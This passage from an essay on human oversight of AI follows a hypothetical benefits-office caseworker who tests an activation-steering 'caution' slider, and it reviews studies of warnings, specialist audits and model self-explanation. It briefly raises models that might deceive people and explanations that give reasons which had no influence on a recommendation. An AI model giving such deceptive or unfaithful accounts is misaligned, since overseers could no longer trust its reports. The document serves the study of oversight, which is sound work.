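The experiment had no group that practised without feedback and no separate test afterwards, so some of the gain may have come from learning how the scoring worked. The researchers also sorted people into language groups partly by how well they rated translations, so some of the best error-spotters will have ended up in the fluent group. Even so, participants seem to have learned something about when the system fails without learning anything about the network inside it. This kind of practice is easy to provide, so a tool that shows internals ought to do better.

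### A caseworker with a "caution" slider

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read sickness benefit applications and recommend whether to grant them, refuse them or refer them to a caseworker. The supplier has added a slider labelled "caution", which steers the model's activations as DimSteer's sliders do. The model recommends refusing a cleaner whose doctor's note has no date. When a caseworker raises the slider, the recommendation changes to "refer", and the caseworker concludes that caution protects applicants from hasty refusals.

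But the same label would fit a slider that makes the model more reluctant to pay people who may not qualify. To find out which kind of slider it is, the caseworker needs to try more than one case, and the tool should ask for a prediction before every change. The caseworker might write, "Fewer refusals, more referrals, the same number of grants." Clerc and colleagues' pupils practised making such predictions, although the workshop included much else. In the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people lowered their opinion of their own understanding mainly after seeing how their predictions turned out. Osman found that people who had to state rules learned more about a system, whether they acted on it or watched. These studies are fairly good evidence for asking people to state what they expect, but nobody has tested this by itself in a tool for changing model internals.

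The designers should also choose the caseworker's first experiments and check them in advance. At Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, one philosophy student wanted to study rhyme, but the model completed the first prompt with a common word that didn't rhyme. Another student produced more graphs than they could look at. Both had good questions and needed help with the experiment. The slider could come with four closed cases. Raising caution might change nothing in one, turn a refusal into a referral in another, and turn a grant into a referral in a third. In the fourth it might turn a referral into a refusal, which would disprove the idea that caution always favours the applicant. The evidence for choosing the first experiments in advance comes mostly from watching small groups struggle, though it agrees with classroom research on guided exploration.

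After that, the tool should show what the slider does to everyone else. It could run the model on 500 closed cases in which senior staff have confirmed the right decision. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Recommendations | Caution at 0 | Caution at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, 240 eligible people who applied in the local language | 24 | 6 |
| Wrong refusals, 60 eligible people with translated applications | 6 | 15 |
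| Wrong grants, 200 ineligible people | 20 | 10 |
| Referrals to a caseworker, all 500 people | 50 | 130 |

The caseworker predicted fewer refusals, and wrong refusals fell from 30 to 21. But the rate of wrong refusals among eligible people with translated applications rose from 10% to 25%. A tool that displayed only the total would have hidden this. The caseworker also has 80 more files to read, which may leave less time for each.

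Once the caseworker has seen the pattern, they can start to diagnose it by rewriting a few of the translated applications in fluent language, keeping every fact the same, and running them again. If the wrong refusals disappear, the model is probably reacting to the phrasing. If they remain, the cause may be something else these applications have in common, such as foreign medical certificates. The caseworker can do this without knowing which activations are involved.

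There is strong technical evidence that steering has side effects, so a tool that hides them will mislead people. How much people learn from seeing them is less certain. The best evidence comes from Kulesza and colleagues' email classifier, which highlighted every message a correction had moved. But its users also had explanations and adjustable weights, so the highlighting may have contributed little to their improved understanding.

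Tools should also show each result's limits beside it. For the table, the note might read, "Tested at +1 only, on cases from 2025, with no self-employed applicants." For a single patch in PatchLens, it might read, "This result covers only these two sentences." The limits are well established, but no experiment has shown that overseers draw better conclusions after reading them. A specific note is more likely to help than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because the caseworker can act on it by not using the setting for self-employed applicants.

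Changes should be reversible. Resetting a slider does not recall a refusal letter that has already been sent, so caseworkers should experiment on a copy of the system that handles only closed cases. If they could adjust the live system, two applicants with identical circumstances might get different recommendations depending on who was working that day. Any approved change to the live setting should appear in the system's logs, which the AI Act will generally require organisations to keep for at least six months. The recommendation to make changes reversible is based on the harm mistakes can cause, because researchers have not measured whether reversibility helps people learn.

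### Testing the caseworker

Before the office relies on the caseworker's judgement, it should test that judgement on cases new to the caseworker. This rule has the best evidence. Neither self-assessment nor a quiz on how the system works can replace the test. Among Clerc and colleagues' pupils, self-reported views and knowledge of generative AI had almost no correlation with final scores (0.01). After reading the full text, Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, yet they rejected more of its correct answers. Rismani and colleagues' better-informed participants were worse at checking despite scoring higher on the quiz.

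The office has to count needless objections as well as missed errors. Suppose the test contains 40 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Anna challenges eight of the wrong ones and three of the 30 correct ones. Ben also challenges eight of the wrong ones, but 24 of the correct ones. Both caught 80% of the errors, but Ben challenged 80% of all the recommendations. He could have done equally well by ignoring the files and objecting to four recommendations in five at random. A lesson that only makes people more suspicious will produce results like Ben's.

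Ten errors are also too few to tell how well Anna catches errors. Someone who catches eight out of ten may have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the test contained 50 errors and Anna caught 40, the range would narrow to between 66% and 90%. The office would need to include enough translated applications to measure her success rate on them separately. It would also need to repeat the test when the supplier updates the model, because the new version may fail on different cases.

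To find out whether the slider was worth having, the office should give the same test to caseworkers who practised on the same 500 cases without it. They might do equally well. In that case, the caseworkers who used the slider learned just how the slider works, which matters only if the office intends to use it.

### Warnings, specialists and models that explain themselves

Warnings are the easiest alternative to provide, but general ones have worked poorly. TRR 318, a research centre in Germany, describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

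A warning can also point to a particular part of an output. Han and colleagues showed some participants translations with likely errors highlighted, and showed others the software's transcript of the speech.

| 15 people in each group | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People with highlights got the most answers right, but tended to send every highlighted sentence to the translator and lost points for it. Han and colleagues conclude that highlighting encourages over-reliance and does little to help people understand the system. That seems right, but a benefits office might still prefer the highlights, because wrongly refusing an applicant does far more harm than an extra review. The office should not expect highlights as accurate as these, though, because the software that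 produced them had access to a correct English version of each passage, which nobody has when the system is in use.

A further problem with warnings based on activations is that someone has to establish what the numbers mean. In the chart experiments at MIT, people's judgements moved closer to the displayed scores, but it remained unclear whether they also moved closer to the chatbot's behaviour. A caseworker who gets an "overcautious" warning needs to know how often such warnings have been right on past applications.

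An office could instead have specialists examine the model and report to the overseers. Specialists have the time and access for checks that caseworkers can't run, such as repeating an intervention across many layers and settings. But specialists can miss things too. Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists took interpretability charts at face value, and specialists may not know that an undated doctor's note is common and easy to fix.

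Specialists could run the 500 cases and write their findings as predictions that a caseworker can check, such as "at +1, the model wrongly refuses about one in four eligible people with translated applications". Caseworkers could then look for exceptions and send back cases the specialists hadn't thought of. No experiment has compared this arrangement with giving caseworkers a slider, but it is probably the better choice for most offices, because it leaves the technical work to people who can do it and still lets caseworkers test what they are told. The drawback is delay, so a caseworker must be able to pause the system before the specialists have found the cause.

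The model might also explain itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose long conversations in which a language model works out what the user understands and uses this to help them understand the model. They call this "agentic interpretability" and contrast it with methods that inspect the network's internals. Unlike sliders and activation grids, the model could adapt its explanations to the user. A caseworker could ask why it recommended refusal, say which part of the answer made no sense, and get another explanation in the language of benefits rules.

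Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may give up completeness for interactivity. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive people. They also expect it to be hard to evaluate, because the user's replies become part of the method. Two caseworkers who ask different questions will get different explanations, and the one who asks better questions may learn more.

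A model's explanation can be wrong even if the model isn't deceptive, because the explanation is more generated text and may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the recommendation. Caseworkers can still use it as a source of ideas to test. If the explanation for refusing the cleaner's application is that the doctor's note had no date, the caseworker can add a date to a copy of the application and run it again. If the model still recommends refusal, either another factor was enough by itself or the date never mattered.
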